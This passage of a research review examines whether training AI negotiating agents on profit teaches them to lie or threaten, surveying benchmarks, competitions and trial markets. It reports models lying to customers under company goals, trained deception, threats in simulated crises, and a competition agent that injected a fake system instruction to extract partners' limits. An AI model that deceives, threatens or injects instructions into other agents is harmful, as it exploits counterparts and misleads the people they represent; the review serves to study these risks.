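The −0.3 penalty for an impasse discourages brinkmanship. Suppose a tougher stance would raise the seller's score in completed deals from 0.5 to 0.6. With the penalty, the stance raises the seller's overall average only if it loses fewer than one deal in nine. If an impasse scored 0, the threshold would be one in six.

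After training, each seller negotiated with two buyers it had not faced in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in the same 1,152 negotiations as its untrained version. Tabacof and Joglekar tried two learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights.

| Model size, in billions of effective parameters | Score before training | Gain at the lower learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
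|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Bigger models gained more at the lower rate, but tripling the rate removed most of that pattern. The researchers also trained each model only once per rate, and the two smaller models have a different internal design. The results are better evidence that profit training works on models of many sizes than that size determines how well it works.

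The larger sellers learned to open with ambitious terms. Before training, the 12-billion model named contract terms in its first message in 2 per cent of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, it did so in 77 per cent, and the 31-billion model did so almost every time. If buyers had accepted those opening terms, the two sellers would have scored 0.74 and 0.76. The final deals scored about 0.13 lower, so the sellers made concessions after their opening offers.

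The models bargained politely. In one car sale, the 12-billion-parameter seller thanked the buyer for keeping the premium interior, wrote "that means a lot to me", and agreed to a price of $40,000 on condition that the deal included a service plan and accessories. This is a conditional demand, but the only consequence of refusing it is more haggling.

The source of the extra money depended on the training run. At the lower rate, the buyers lost about 90 per cent as much as the two larger sellers gained. At the higher rate, they lost about half as much as the sellers gained, and the two sides' combined score rose by about 0.04. The payoff reward was the same in both cases, so it did not determine whether a seller took more from its partner or found better trades.

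In a further run at ten times the lower rate, more than half of the 2.3-billion-parameter seller's messages came to begin with "I appreciate", and in talks that failed it repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. It gained 0.11 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the GPT models it had trained against, and nothing detectable against Claude Sonnet 5. The seller learned to be stubborn because that worked against one family of buyers, and the overall average hid that it failed elsewhere. A seller that had learned to threaten partners who give in easily could have an equally good average.

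Tabacof and Joglekar contrast their results with *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, in which Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to bargain over a single price. Reinforcement learning recovered deals that those models had been losing but reduced the surplus they earned. At the lower rate, the smallest Gemma seller instead closed fewer deals (91 per cent, down from 94), but its score in completed deals rose from 0.47 to 0.50. Agents trained to maximise a payoff can therefore become more willing to concede or more demanding, depending on where they start and how much they lose when talks fail.

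### Rewards that favoured the company

One result goes against the link between profit and deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test in which a model works as a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not pay what it owes. Its 112 cases are based on real laws or retailers' policies and cover eight areas, including refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The customer is entitled to what they ask for in 64 of the cases, and a refusal is correct in the other 48.

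Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to check whether it knows what the customer is owed. Only models that answer correctly go on to the scored conversation, so ignorance can't explain a false denial. The agent then receives a private business goal that favours the company and never mentions lying. The researchers compare its behaviour with that of agents explicitly told to deceive and agents under no pressure.

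Across 18 models, the rate of lying under the business goal alone varied widely between model families. When the researchers used the test to train models, no reward that favoured the company raised the rate of lying by more than chance variation, though training for honesty lowered it. Directly rewarding successful deception didn't make lies under the business goal more frequent, but it did make the remaining lies more successful in conversations where the agent had no reason to lie.

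This seems to contradict Miceli-Barone and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. KnownLieBench counts false claims, each backed by an exact quotation from the agent. The bargaining judge also marks down misleading remarks, and perhaps greedy offers. A model could therefore become much harder to bargain with on the judge's scale without telling more of the lies that KnownLieBench counts.

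The settings differ as well. A customer can catch the agent in a lie by looking up the refund policy, and will then trust it less in the next case. A seller can't see a buyer's true budget, so a bluff about it carries no such risk. People also expect exaggeration in haggling but not at a refund desk, and models that learned from human writing may share that expectation. A null result can also come from rewards too weak to change much. This one does count against the broad claim that any reward for serving the company's interest breeds lies, but it is weaker evidence about haggling, where lies are less risky and harder to catch.

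### What the studies could have detected

| Study | Reward | Value of no deal | What the agent could do | Partner | Threats counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Buyer's share of the surplus, −1 for a bid over budget | 0 | Write messages, bid, accept, reject, leave | Untrained copy of the same model | No |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Own share of the surplus | 0 | Write messages, name a price or decline to deal | Untrained model, or itself | No, but a judge scored honesty |
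| Tabacof and Joglekar | Own score from the contract, minus small penalties | −0.3 | Write messages, propose terms, accept | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | No |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | Several, including rewards that favour the company | None, since the agent either grants the claim or withholds it | Read records, write to the customer, grant or withhold | Simulated customer who can check the policy | The main measure is false claims |

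Rewarding a model for its payoff can teach it to threaten only if the model can take a harmful action, its partner gives in, it tries the tactic often enough, and nobody later punishes the threats. The three bargaining studies easily meet the last condition because no partner remembers earlier negotiations.

These studies give agents little harm to threaten. The agents can write whatever they like, but the worst they can do is refuse to deal. An agent could invent a harm, such as a bad review, but the sellers in the Liu study were instructed only to get a high price, so a review would damage nothing they had a reason to protect. The refund desk comes closer, because withholding money the company owes is a real harm by the moral baseline. Telling a customer who is owed cash "Take store credit or you'll get nothing" would count as a threat, but KnownLieBench would classify it as a false claim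 about the customer's rights.

The models may also have tried threats too rarely for training to reinforce them much. If the untrained buyer threatened once in 10,000 negotiations, all 60 rounds of the Liu study would have produced about three threats. At the same rate, Tabacof and Joglekar would have seen about one per seller. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not hold threats back in the Liu study, because the researchers set it to zero.

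Miceli-Barone and colleagues call one buyer's statement in their transcripts a "threat". The buyer, an untrained GPT-5.2, offered 90 cents for a packet of salt and said that otherwise it would "just buy from the market". The market price was much higher, at $1.45, and the deal closed at about $1.08. By the stricter definition, the buyer was bluffing about walking away rather than making a threat.

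These designs are well suited to studying deception. Because the researchers know every buyer's budget and every seller's cost, a program could check statements such as "I can go no higher" against the true figures before and after training. This would avoid the need for a judge, which might confuse lies with greedy offers. Liu and colleagues could have counted their buyer's bluffs this way but did not.

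If the transcripts from these experiments contain no threats, the reward may not favour them, or the agents may have had nothing to threaten with. The published measures, like those of the self-play studies, could also miss a threat that did occur. Searching the saved conversations for threats of invented harms would at least show whether the models ever make them. To find out whether training on profit makes threats more common, researchers would have to add a harmful action to the rules, as they would in the "Deal or No Deal" game.

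## Do language models threaten when no one trained them to bargain?

The negotiators trained on profit could have learned to threaten only if they sometimes made threats to begin with and their partners sometimes gave in. Experiments on models with no bargaining training offer some evidence on both points. But a threat in these experiments may come from a model that was given only a goal, such as getting the best price, or from one that was told to be ruthless. A model that threatens when told to might never do so unprompted.

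### Models with only a goal

In early 2024, models without special instructions negotiated meekly. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three games for pairs of models. In one, the players swap two kinds of resources. In another, a seller whose item cost 40 haggles with a buyer who would pay 60, the same limits as in the desk example. The third is an ultimatum game played over several turns. Player 1 holds 100 dollars, either player can propose a split, and both get nothing if they never agree.

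When GPT-4 played this ultimatum game against itself, Player 2 never got more than half. In its private reasoning, one Player 2 described an offer of 50 dollars as "very generous" and saw no downside to accepting it. In the price game, players tended to propose a price midway between the last two offers. A buyer who valued the item at about ten times its cost answered the seller's opening price with a higher one 41 per cent of the time.

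Shah, Agarwal and colleagues later compared four models with human negotiators in *LLM Rationalis?*. The models opened near the extremes whatever their leverage, used few tactics and occasionally deceived. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several frontier models and some purpose-built statistical agents played the same trading games. The language models preferred conservative trades and earned about as much as people did. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they earned the most. Tougher bargaining would therefore probably have earned the language models more in those games, and rewarding a cautious model for its payoff could push it to bargain harder without any threats.

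Players in these games can threaten little beyond refusing to trade, but a simulated nuclear crisis gives them much more to threaten. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models play opposing states and send each other signals. It counted 285 conditional threats, which are messages of the explicit form "if you X, I will Y". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them and Claude made 34.

Models can therefore make many threats without any training in bargaining, and one model may make seven times as many as another. But threats are more to be expected in a nuclear stand-off than in the sale of a desk. In one printed message, GPT-5.2 warned its rival against "further territorial advances". It was trying to stop the other side from taking something, which is less objectionable under the moral baseline than demanding a concession. When the same model haggled over salt in a study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues,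 it warned only that it would buy elsewhere.

### Insults, begging and patience

Bianchi and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model how to behave as well as what to achieve. GPT-4 without a persona always played first, against another GPT-4 that had one of two personas or none. Each pairing played each game 80 times. The "cunning" persona told the model to be sly, then added "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." The "desperate" persona told it to fake desperation and beg, and neither persona mentioned threats.

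A model could raise its payoff by 20 per cent against the ordinary GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, the player with a cunning persona got more than its opponent in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, while the player without a persona never did. But the cunning player's average payoff was about 49 dollars, much the same as without the persona, because some games ended with no deal and both players got nothing.

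In one game, the cunning player responded to a proposed even split with contempt, demanded at least 70 dollars and got 65. If all its deals had closed at 65, its average of 49 would mean that about one game in four ended without a deal. Player 1's average would then have dropped from about 51 dollars to 26, and the players' combined average from 100 to 75. A developer who looked only at the agent's win rate would call the insults a success, but training on its payoff would neither encourage nor discourage them. Such training would have favoured begging, which is deceptive but threatens nobody.

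*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo milder personas, built from short descriptions of personality traits. Pairs of agents had up to six rounds to divide 100 dollars, and both got nothing if they didn't reach a deal. A disagreeable agent that reached a deal with an agreeable one took 67 dollars if it made the first offer and 59 if it didn't. But disagreeable agents reached no deals with highly conscientious agents, agents low in openness, or other disagreeable agents. Accommodating personas had the highest average payoffs because they closed the most deals.

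The disagreeable agent's advantage shrank when the two players divided apples, bananas and crepes, which they valued differently. Agents reached a deal in 89 per cent of these games, compared with 64 per cent when they divided only money. The more cooperative personas were better at finding trades that suited both sides. Toxic language came mostly from agents low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism, rather than from the disagreeable ones.

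A prompt can also move the price without any hostility. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated supply-chain deals and separated how patient the prompt told the agent to be from how much delay cost the company it represented. The prompted patience had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the surplus, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. A company may therefore get more from its suppliers by telling its agent to be patient.

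### Threats on the road

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents divided road space with various goals, such as seeking a fair division or getting as much road as possible, even at the other group's expense. Nobody told them to threaten. Their private notes contained 16 threats in 4,958 turns, or about one in every 310 turns.

The agents' public messages contained more threats. The researchers don't give a total, but their other figures imply a minimum. When an agent's private note showed an intention to push the other side into conceding, 13.6 per cent of the public messages (236) only offered evidence and 9.3 per cent were threats. That makes about 1,735 such notes and about 160 threats, or 3 per cent of all turns, not counting any threats that followed other kinds of private note.

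Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap between private notes and public messages. The rules for notes were stricter, so an agent's plan to stand firm or raise its claim did not by itself count as a threat. The public label also covers some hard bargaining, such as using the fallback as leverage, so 3 per cent is not a rate of threats in the strict sense.

Zhou and colleagues don't report whether agents did better or worse in negotiations where they made a threat, but their results suggest that confrontation in general makes a deal less likely. Agents reached a deal in about 30 per cent of negotiations when both had aggressive goals, and in nearly all when both had fair goals. In all 330 failed negotiations, but only 20 of the 750 successful ones, there was at least one moment when an agent pushed or dismissed the other and the other responded by claiming more road.

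This association is partly built in, because talks fail only when the claims stay too high, and failed talks last longer, giving such a moment more time to occur. Pressure also sometimes worked. Agents lowered their claims after 52 per cent of pushes in the talks that succeeded, compared with 24 per cent in the talks that failed. In one printed example of failed talks, the two agents' claims rose from a combined 105 per cent of the road to 142 per cent, while their messages moved from criticism to pressure to a threat.

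In another printed negotiation, this small model judged its own position poorly. Self-driving cars filled 70 per cent of the road's capacity and human drivers 20 per cent, so without a deal the cars would get about 78 per cent of the road and the humans 22. In the last round, the cars' agent claimed only 65 per cent and urged the other side to accept, to avoid "an allocation dictated by outdated traffic models", even though that allocation would have given the cars more.

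The human drivers' agent could have closed the deal by claiming 35 per cent. Instead, it called the message a threat in its private note and claimed 50, so its side ended up with 22. The agent mistook a clumsy appeal for a threat and acted against its side's interests by refusing an offer worth more than its fallback, so its refusals are weak evidence of how a more capable partner would respond to pressure.

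### How model counterparts respond

Models vary widely in how readily they give in to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes 101 scenarios, written with GPT-4's help, in which a model has to decide whether to give in to a threat. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in.

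Other models gave in to almost anything. Even strong ones often yielded to pointless threats as much as to real ones. An example of a pointless threat is "suspend your campaign or I'll spend 100 dollars on baking pineapple pizzas". The researchers suspect that this comes from human writing, where someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think the target cares. Both habits interfered with the experiment, so the researchers changed the instructions to make responses more varied and stop models from yielding to pointless threats. The main results therefore don't show how often models give in without those changes. Some of the work also used an older model, GPT-3.5, which the team fine-tuned in April 2024.

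In the nuclear crises, the other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 threats, or 27 per cent. To tell whether the threats helped, one would need to know how often states de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Credibility seems to have made little difference. GPT-5.2 consistently failed to follow its threats with matching action, while Claude's actions stayed closer to its words, yet opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. Claude made only 34 threats, so the two-point gap could easily be chance.

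How models respond to ultimatums depends on how the game is presented. When Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it accepted almost any amount above zero, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. When they added one more turn, GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer shrank, even though the final choice was still between the offer and nothing. In Noh and Chang's multi-item games, 64 of the 130 that reached the last round ended with a refusal that left both sides with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as pure maximisers.

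Verbal pressure alone had little effect on newer models. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 openly available models as agents for consumers who wanted a refund, a deposit back or a good price for a bicycle. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, replays each situation with a scripted counterpart that uses different tactics. An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without exceeding its client's limit or its own authority, or revealing secrets. With a cooperative counterpart, the models succeeded 38 per cent of the time on average. The table shows how each tactic changed that figure, in percentage points.

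| Counterpart's tactic | Change in success | Change in the share of talks with a breach of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowball offers and slow concessions | −7 | +6 |
| Stonewalling, including false "final" offers | −9 | +3 |
| A pretext for requesting private facts | −3 | +4 |
| False urgency | 0 | +1 |
| An invented legal or policy cap | +1 | 0 |
| Instructions to the AI hidden in a message | −12 | +16 |

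The agents broke their duties hardly more often than usual when the counterpart claimed false urgency or invented a cap. Those tactics change only what the counterpart writes, whereas lowballing and stonewalling change what it concedes and when. Hidden instructions did the most damage, but they exploit a model's habit of following commands rather than a tendency to give in to pressure. None of the tactics was a threat. The breach rate can also miss an agent that settles for much less than it could have got, because the agent breaches no duty if it stays within its client's limit, asks for approval where it has to and keeps the client's secrets. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that models would resist a threat.

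One of the agents came close to making a threat itself. An internet company had offered a customer a credit of $140. Her agent, a version of Google's Gemma 4, asked for $165 and added that she would file a formal complaint if she got less than $145. A complaint about a bill is connected to the demand, so the moral baseline allows it. But a speaker who says what will avert a harm has to name terms, and this agent named the lowest credit its client would accept. The company settled at exactly $145.

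### What training would have to work with

In the split of 10, an ordinary offer earns A 5. If A's partner ignores every threat and still agrees to an even split, a threat also earns 5, so training doesn't favor threats over ordinary offers, however often A tries them. If A carries out its threats, they earn −1 and training makes them rarer.

This changes when A's partner is weaker. The table gives A's average payoff against three partners. The middle one gives way 27 per cent of the time, a rate taken from the nuclear crises only for illustration.

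| What A does | Partner never gives way | Partner gives way 27% of the time | Partner always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no threats | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Makes empty threats | 5 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Carries out its threats when refused | −1 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

A gains from making empty threats against the middle partner, even though nearly three in four fail. This assumes that a refusal has no further consequences for A. If the partner walked out after more than about 18 per cent of the threats it refused, A would do better without empty threats.

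In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the agent's counterpart offers more when the agent shares relevant evidence or takes the case to a higher level, but warnings in messages do not change its offer. An agent trained there could learn to escalate a case, but it would gain nothing by threatening to.

Developers could also end up with a weak partner by accident. A partner prompted only to maximise its payoff may accept very low offers. A partner that yields to threats about pizza would reward any threat, whatever its content, so the score would give the agent no reason to prefer harmless threats to harmful ones. But a partner's responses seem fairly easy to change. After training on 69 of the scenarios, GPT-3.5 reacted to threats to burn money much as it had reacted to threats of real harm. Developers could probably use similar training to make a partner refuse more often.

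Training against a mix of weak and stubborn partners might not solve the problem. Suppose one partner in ten always gives way and the rest never do. If A threatens everyone and carries out its threats, it averages −0.15, compared with 5 if it never threatens. But if A can recognise the weak partners from their first few messages, as the disagreeable agents might have recognised the agreeable ones, it can threaten only them and average 5.25. Training methods that compare several attempts at the same scenario would quickly reinforce this strategy, because against a weak partner a threat scores 7.5 and an ordinary offer 5. The agent would then make no threats when tested against stubborn partners, but would still threaten anyone who seemed likely to give in.

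## What happens when agents bargain in competitions and trial markets?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the partner that an agent bargained with, and that choice strongly affected which tactics worked. In a contest or a market, the partners represent other people, who want their own agents to do well. These partners react to ruthless bargaining in many different ways, and some leave.

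### The MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026). The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and had backgrounds in computer science, business and negotiation. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In each round, every agent met every other agent twice per scenario, for a total of 180,098 negotiations (254 × 253 + 3 × 197 × 196).

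The researchers scored the agents on four criteria:

- Value claimed, meaning how far the price beat the agent's outside option, or how many points it earned from a contract.
- Value created, meaning both sides' contract points added together.
- Subjective value, meaning how the other agent rated the outcome, the process and the relationship.
- Efficiency, meaning how few messages the agents needed.

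An agent that reached no deal scored 0 for value claimed in a price negotiation and 500 out of a possible 3,500 points in a contract negotiation.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs). Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts got better prices and more contract points, and their partners rated them more highly. Agents with more dominant prompts also got better prices, but dominance had no clear effect on contract points.

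Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer contract points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals. Part of the gap per deal may come from which deals the agents closed. A warm agent that reaches a deal with a difficult partner will probably get poor terms, which lower its average. If a cold agent fails to reach a deal with the same partner, that negotiation is left out of its average.

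These are associations, because the researchers didn't assign warmth at random. The people who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better in other ways, and the main model doesn't control for this because it includes only the two ratings. The satisfaction scores also came from AI agents. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.576, so they account for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

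### "The Art of the Deal" and "Therapist 2.0"

A press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) describes an agent from the competition called "The Art of the Deal", whose creator told it to use "ruthless tactics" and said that only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and so many of its negotiations failed that it also struggled to claim value.

The creator of the agent "Therapist 2.0" told it to think of itself as a therapist and build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It closed deals, claimed value for itself and left its partners satisfied. Its warmth helped it find out what partners would give up, so their satisfaction doesn't prove they got a good deal.

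According to the release, warm agents "consistently outperformed" ruthless ones. That holds if failed negotiations count, and how much they count depends on the score for an impasse. Suppose a warm agent always closes and averages 2,000 contract points, while a ruthless one averages 2,300 in the deals it closes. An impasse scores 500, so the ruthless agent does better overall if fewer than one in six of its negotiations fail. If an impasse scored 0, it would do better only if fewer than about 13 per cent failed.

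This drawback is hard to avoid in a round-robin. An agent trained against one partner can learn how much that partner will concede, but an agent in the final met 196 others, so a single partner that always gave in would have made little difference to its average.

### People who select prompts by score

The entrants optimised their agents without changing any model's weights. They wrote several prompts, watched the resulting agents bargain with one another in a practice environment, and submitted their favourite. After seeing their results in the preliminary round, they had five days to revise their prompts in an improved practice environment before the final. Reinforcement learning makes thousands of small changes in response to a score, while the entrants made only a few changes but could make large ones on purpose. A model may almost never produce a threat by chance in training, but a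 person who thinks of one can add it to a prompt in a minute.

One entrant, "Inject+Voss", used a tactic that works only on machines. It sent its partner a message that looked like a system instruction. The message requested three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. If the partner later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question the negotiation author Chris Voss recommends. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this agent was among the best at claiming value. But its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent for subjective value, which pulled down its overall ranking.

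Agents did not need deception to do well. The agent that earned the most contract points analysed both sides' priorities at length before making an offer, and kept that reasoning hidden. Its partners also gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition.

Threats were less likely to work than either method because, as in most of the earlier bargaining games, agents could do nothing worse to each other than refuse a deal. Annoying the partner also lowered the agent's score for subjective value, which a reward based only on payoff would not count. The researchers searched the transcripts for politeness, gratitude, questions and similar features, but not for threats. They have promised to publish all the transcripts, so others could search them for threats.

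Another contest, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, will reward deception directly in its 2027 edition. Entrants will build agents that try to mislead their opponents, and will earn points both for the agreement and for how well the deception works, so an entrant who picks the best-scoring agent is selecting for skill at deception.

### Selling ping-pong balls and snowboards

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents built on the company's Claude models traded people's real belongings. Anthropic ran it in December 2025 for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

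One participant asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like "a haggler", because the other traders were his colleagues. Another wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude identified the aggressive instructions in the interviews, and the researchers then compared results across four parallel runs of the market.

| What the researchers compared | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value |
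|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | 5.2 percentage points | 0.43 |
| Price a seller got, allowing for the asking price | about $1 more | 0.275 |
| Price a buyer paid | $0.56 more | 0.778 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the instructions had no effect. By the usual standard of 0.05, chance could explain all three differences.

Before the researchers adjusted for asking prices, aggressive sellers got about $6 more for each item sold, but they had also asked for about $26 more. They may have owned more valuable things, in which case the adjustment is right. But a high opening price is also a hard bargaining tactic, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect of bargaining hard.

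The estimates are also imprecise. The p-value implies that aggressive buyers could plausibly have paid anything from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, on items that averaged $20.05. The choice of model had a clearer effect. Buyers whose agent ran on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, paid $2.45 less than those with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and sellers with Opus got $2.68 more. Anthropic concluded that model quality mattered much more than instructions, but the data can't rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers as much as a better model did.

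In one run, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. If people don't notice a price disadvantage, they are unlikely to notice which tactics their agent used to get the price.

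### The book exchange

In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees in six offices traded books through Claude agents, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report by Realtid. The company told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to see that everyone got a book they liked too. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku made a difference of about 0.12.

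According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, each employee gave their agent a ranked list of books. Cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book further down their user's list so that everyone would get one, which some people would call disloyal.

Neither article gives a margin of error. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 and Anthropic ran the exchange once, with about 100 agents in each group, the gap between the groups would typically be off by about 0.03 by chance. The ruthless agents' advantage would be smaller than that error, and Opus's advantage would be four times that error. Several runs would give a more precise estimate.

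The comparison may also overstate how well ruthless agents do, because half of the agents around them were told to be considerate. In a market where every agent was ruthless, none would give way out of consideration, and more negotiations might fail. To test this, researchers would have to run markets with only one kind of agent, as Anthropic did with Opus in Project Deal.

### Why toughness paid in some places

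The most ruthless agent in the MIT competition often got nothing, while the ruthless book traders came out slightly ahead. The statistical agents in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* also benefited from making aggressive proposals, even though these were often rejected.

These results conflict partly because a refusal had different consequences in each setting. In the MIT competition, if a partner walked out, the negotiation ended and the agent got only the score for an impasse. In Project Deal, a seller who lost one buyer could still sell to another. The statistical agents also played with several others over time, so a rejected proposal was not necessarily their last chance. Aggression should do best in settings like the last two, where an agent can make many greedy offers and needs only a few acceptances.

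The agents also faced different counterparts. Entrants in the MIT competition wrote their prompts to win, and the overall winner, "NegoMate", set itself walk-away limits before each negotiation. The agents in Anthropic's markets were all versions of Claude, and some represented people who wanted to stay on good terms with their colleagues. Such polite agents are easier to push into a worse deal. But the aggressive agents were Claude too, and telling an agent to lowball at first is much milder than telling it to win by ruthless tactics.

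The choice of measure can reverse the result even within a single study, as it did for the warm agents' contract points. Among completed deals, the MIT findings agree with research on people, in which hard bargaining brought better economic outcomes. A reward based on payoff would also count failed negotiations, so it would favour agents like Therapist 2.0, which extract value without driving partners away.

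The stakes were low throughout. MIT's entrants competed for recognition and training, and the median price in Project Deal was $12. A buyer who loses a few dollars on a used lamp has much less reason to retaliate than a supplier who loses a year's contract. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, and they note that agents that remember earlier negotiations could make warmth more valuable or change the best balance between warmth and dominance.

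### Agents in business, and the rules they might follow

Companies already use negotiating agents with partners they will deal with again. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals, according to the GlobeNewswire release, and Walmart's system handles more contracts than its staff could negotiate one by one. Pactum, which builds such agents, had an entrant in the MIT competition. In Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, the entrant called the event a reminder of the need for "strong safeguards".

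None of these accounts describes how the agents put pressure on suppliers. If a supplier depends on a single customer, "lower your price or we'll order elsewhere" raises the question of how that dependence arose, as the sole supplier's price increase did.

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes the problem as defending a client without crushing the other side. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, one idea is to give an agent a digitally signed document that states the user's instructions and aims and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how to keep it from becoming too suspicious of other agents. The Financial Times relied on people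 familiar with the company's thinking, and Realtid notes that Anthropic declined to comment.

The company's report on the book exchange compares agents with human intermediaries. According to Realtid's summary, American stockbrokers must look for the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

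A signed mandate could restrain an agent's threats or strengthen them. If it lists the consequences the agent may announce, such as leaving or filing a complaint, the other side can ignore any threat that isn't on the list. If it authorises the agent to retaliate, it works like the forfeit in Schelling's house sale and makes the agent's threats to retaliate easier to believe.

Suspicion involves a similar trade-off. An agent that trusts too easily may concede because of an invented harm or reveal its limits to an agent like Inject+Voss, while one that trusts nobody will dismiss genuine rival offers and lose deals. Checking with the user would help in doubtful cases, but it takes time, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. Agents in Project Deal never checked with their users,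 though Anthropic said this did not reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world.

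## Would rewarding joint gains or fairness remove the incentive?

Rewarding an agent only for its own payoff can teach it to threaten, because its partner's losses don't reduce the reward. Developers could instead score the agent on how well the outcome serves both sides. Whether this removes the incentive to threaten depends on how the reward combines the two payoffs and what it compares them with.

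### Four ways to count the other side

As before, u is a party's payoff from the outcome and d is its payoff at the disagreement point. Four formulas cover most of the proposals:

- **Joint welfare:** u_A + u_B
- **Own payoff with an aversion to inequality:** u_A − α × max(u_B − u_A, 0) − β × max(u_A − u_B, 0)
- **The worse-off party's payoff:** min(u_A − d_A, u_B − d_B)
- **The Nash product:** (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

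The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the inequality formula in 1999 to describe how people behave in bargaining experiments. In it, α is how much A minds being behind and β is how much A minds being ahead.

The table applies each reward to the split of 10, in which A can take an action that lowers A's payoff by 1 and B's by 6. It sets both α and β to 0.75, as in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023), and measures every gain from the original disagreement point of (0, 0).

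| Reward for A | Even split (5, 5) | Threat works (7.5, 2.5) | No deal (0, 0) | B refuses and A acts (−1, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Joint welfare | 10 | 10 | 0 | −7 |
| Aversion to inequality | 5 | 3.75 | 0 | −4.75 |
| Worse-off party's payoff | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −6 |
| Nash product | 25 | 18.75 | 0 | 6 |

The 6 in the bottom row comes from multiplying two losses, which gives a positive number, so a careless version of the Nash product would reward A for hurting both sides. The formula only makes sense when neither party ends up below its baseline, so a developer would have to score all other outcomes below zero.

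Joint welfare is 10 whenever the two sides reach a deal, whether or not A threatens, so rewarding it penalises a threat only when the threat fails. If B refuses with probability q and A always carries out the threat after a refusal, joint welfare averages 10 − 17q. But ordinary offers can also fail, and if one ordinary negotiation in ten ends without a deal, joint welfare averages 9. If a threat frightened B into closing 19 times out of 20, the average would be 9.15, so the reward would favour threatening.

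Rewarding joint welfare can also favor forcing someone into a bad deal. Suppose another deal would give A 14 and leave B 2 worse off than no deal. B would never accept it freely, but might accept it to avoid losing 6. The total is 12, which is higher than the total for the even split. The other three formulas all score the forced deal lower than the even split.

An aversion to inequality deters A only if β is above 0.5, because each unit that A takes from B widens the gap between them by 2. At a β of 0.05, the successful threat would score 7.25, and A would still prefer it to an even split.

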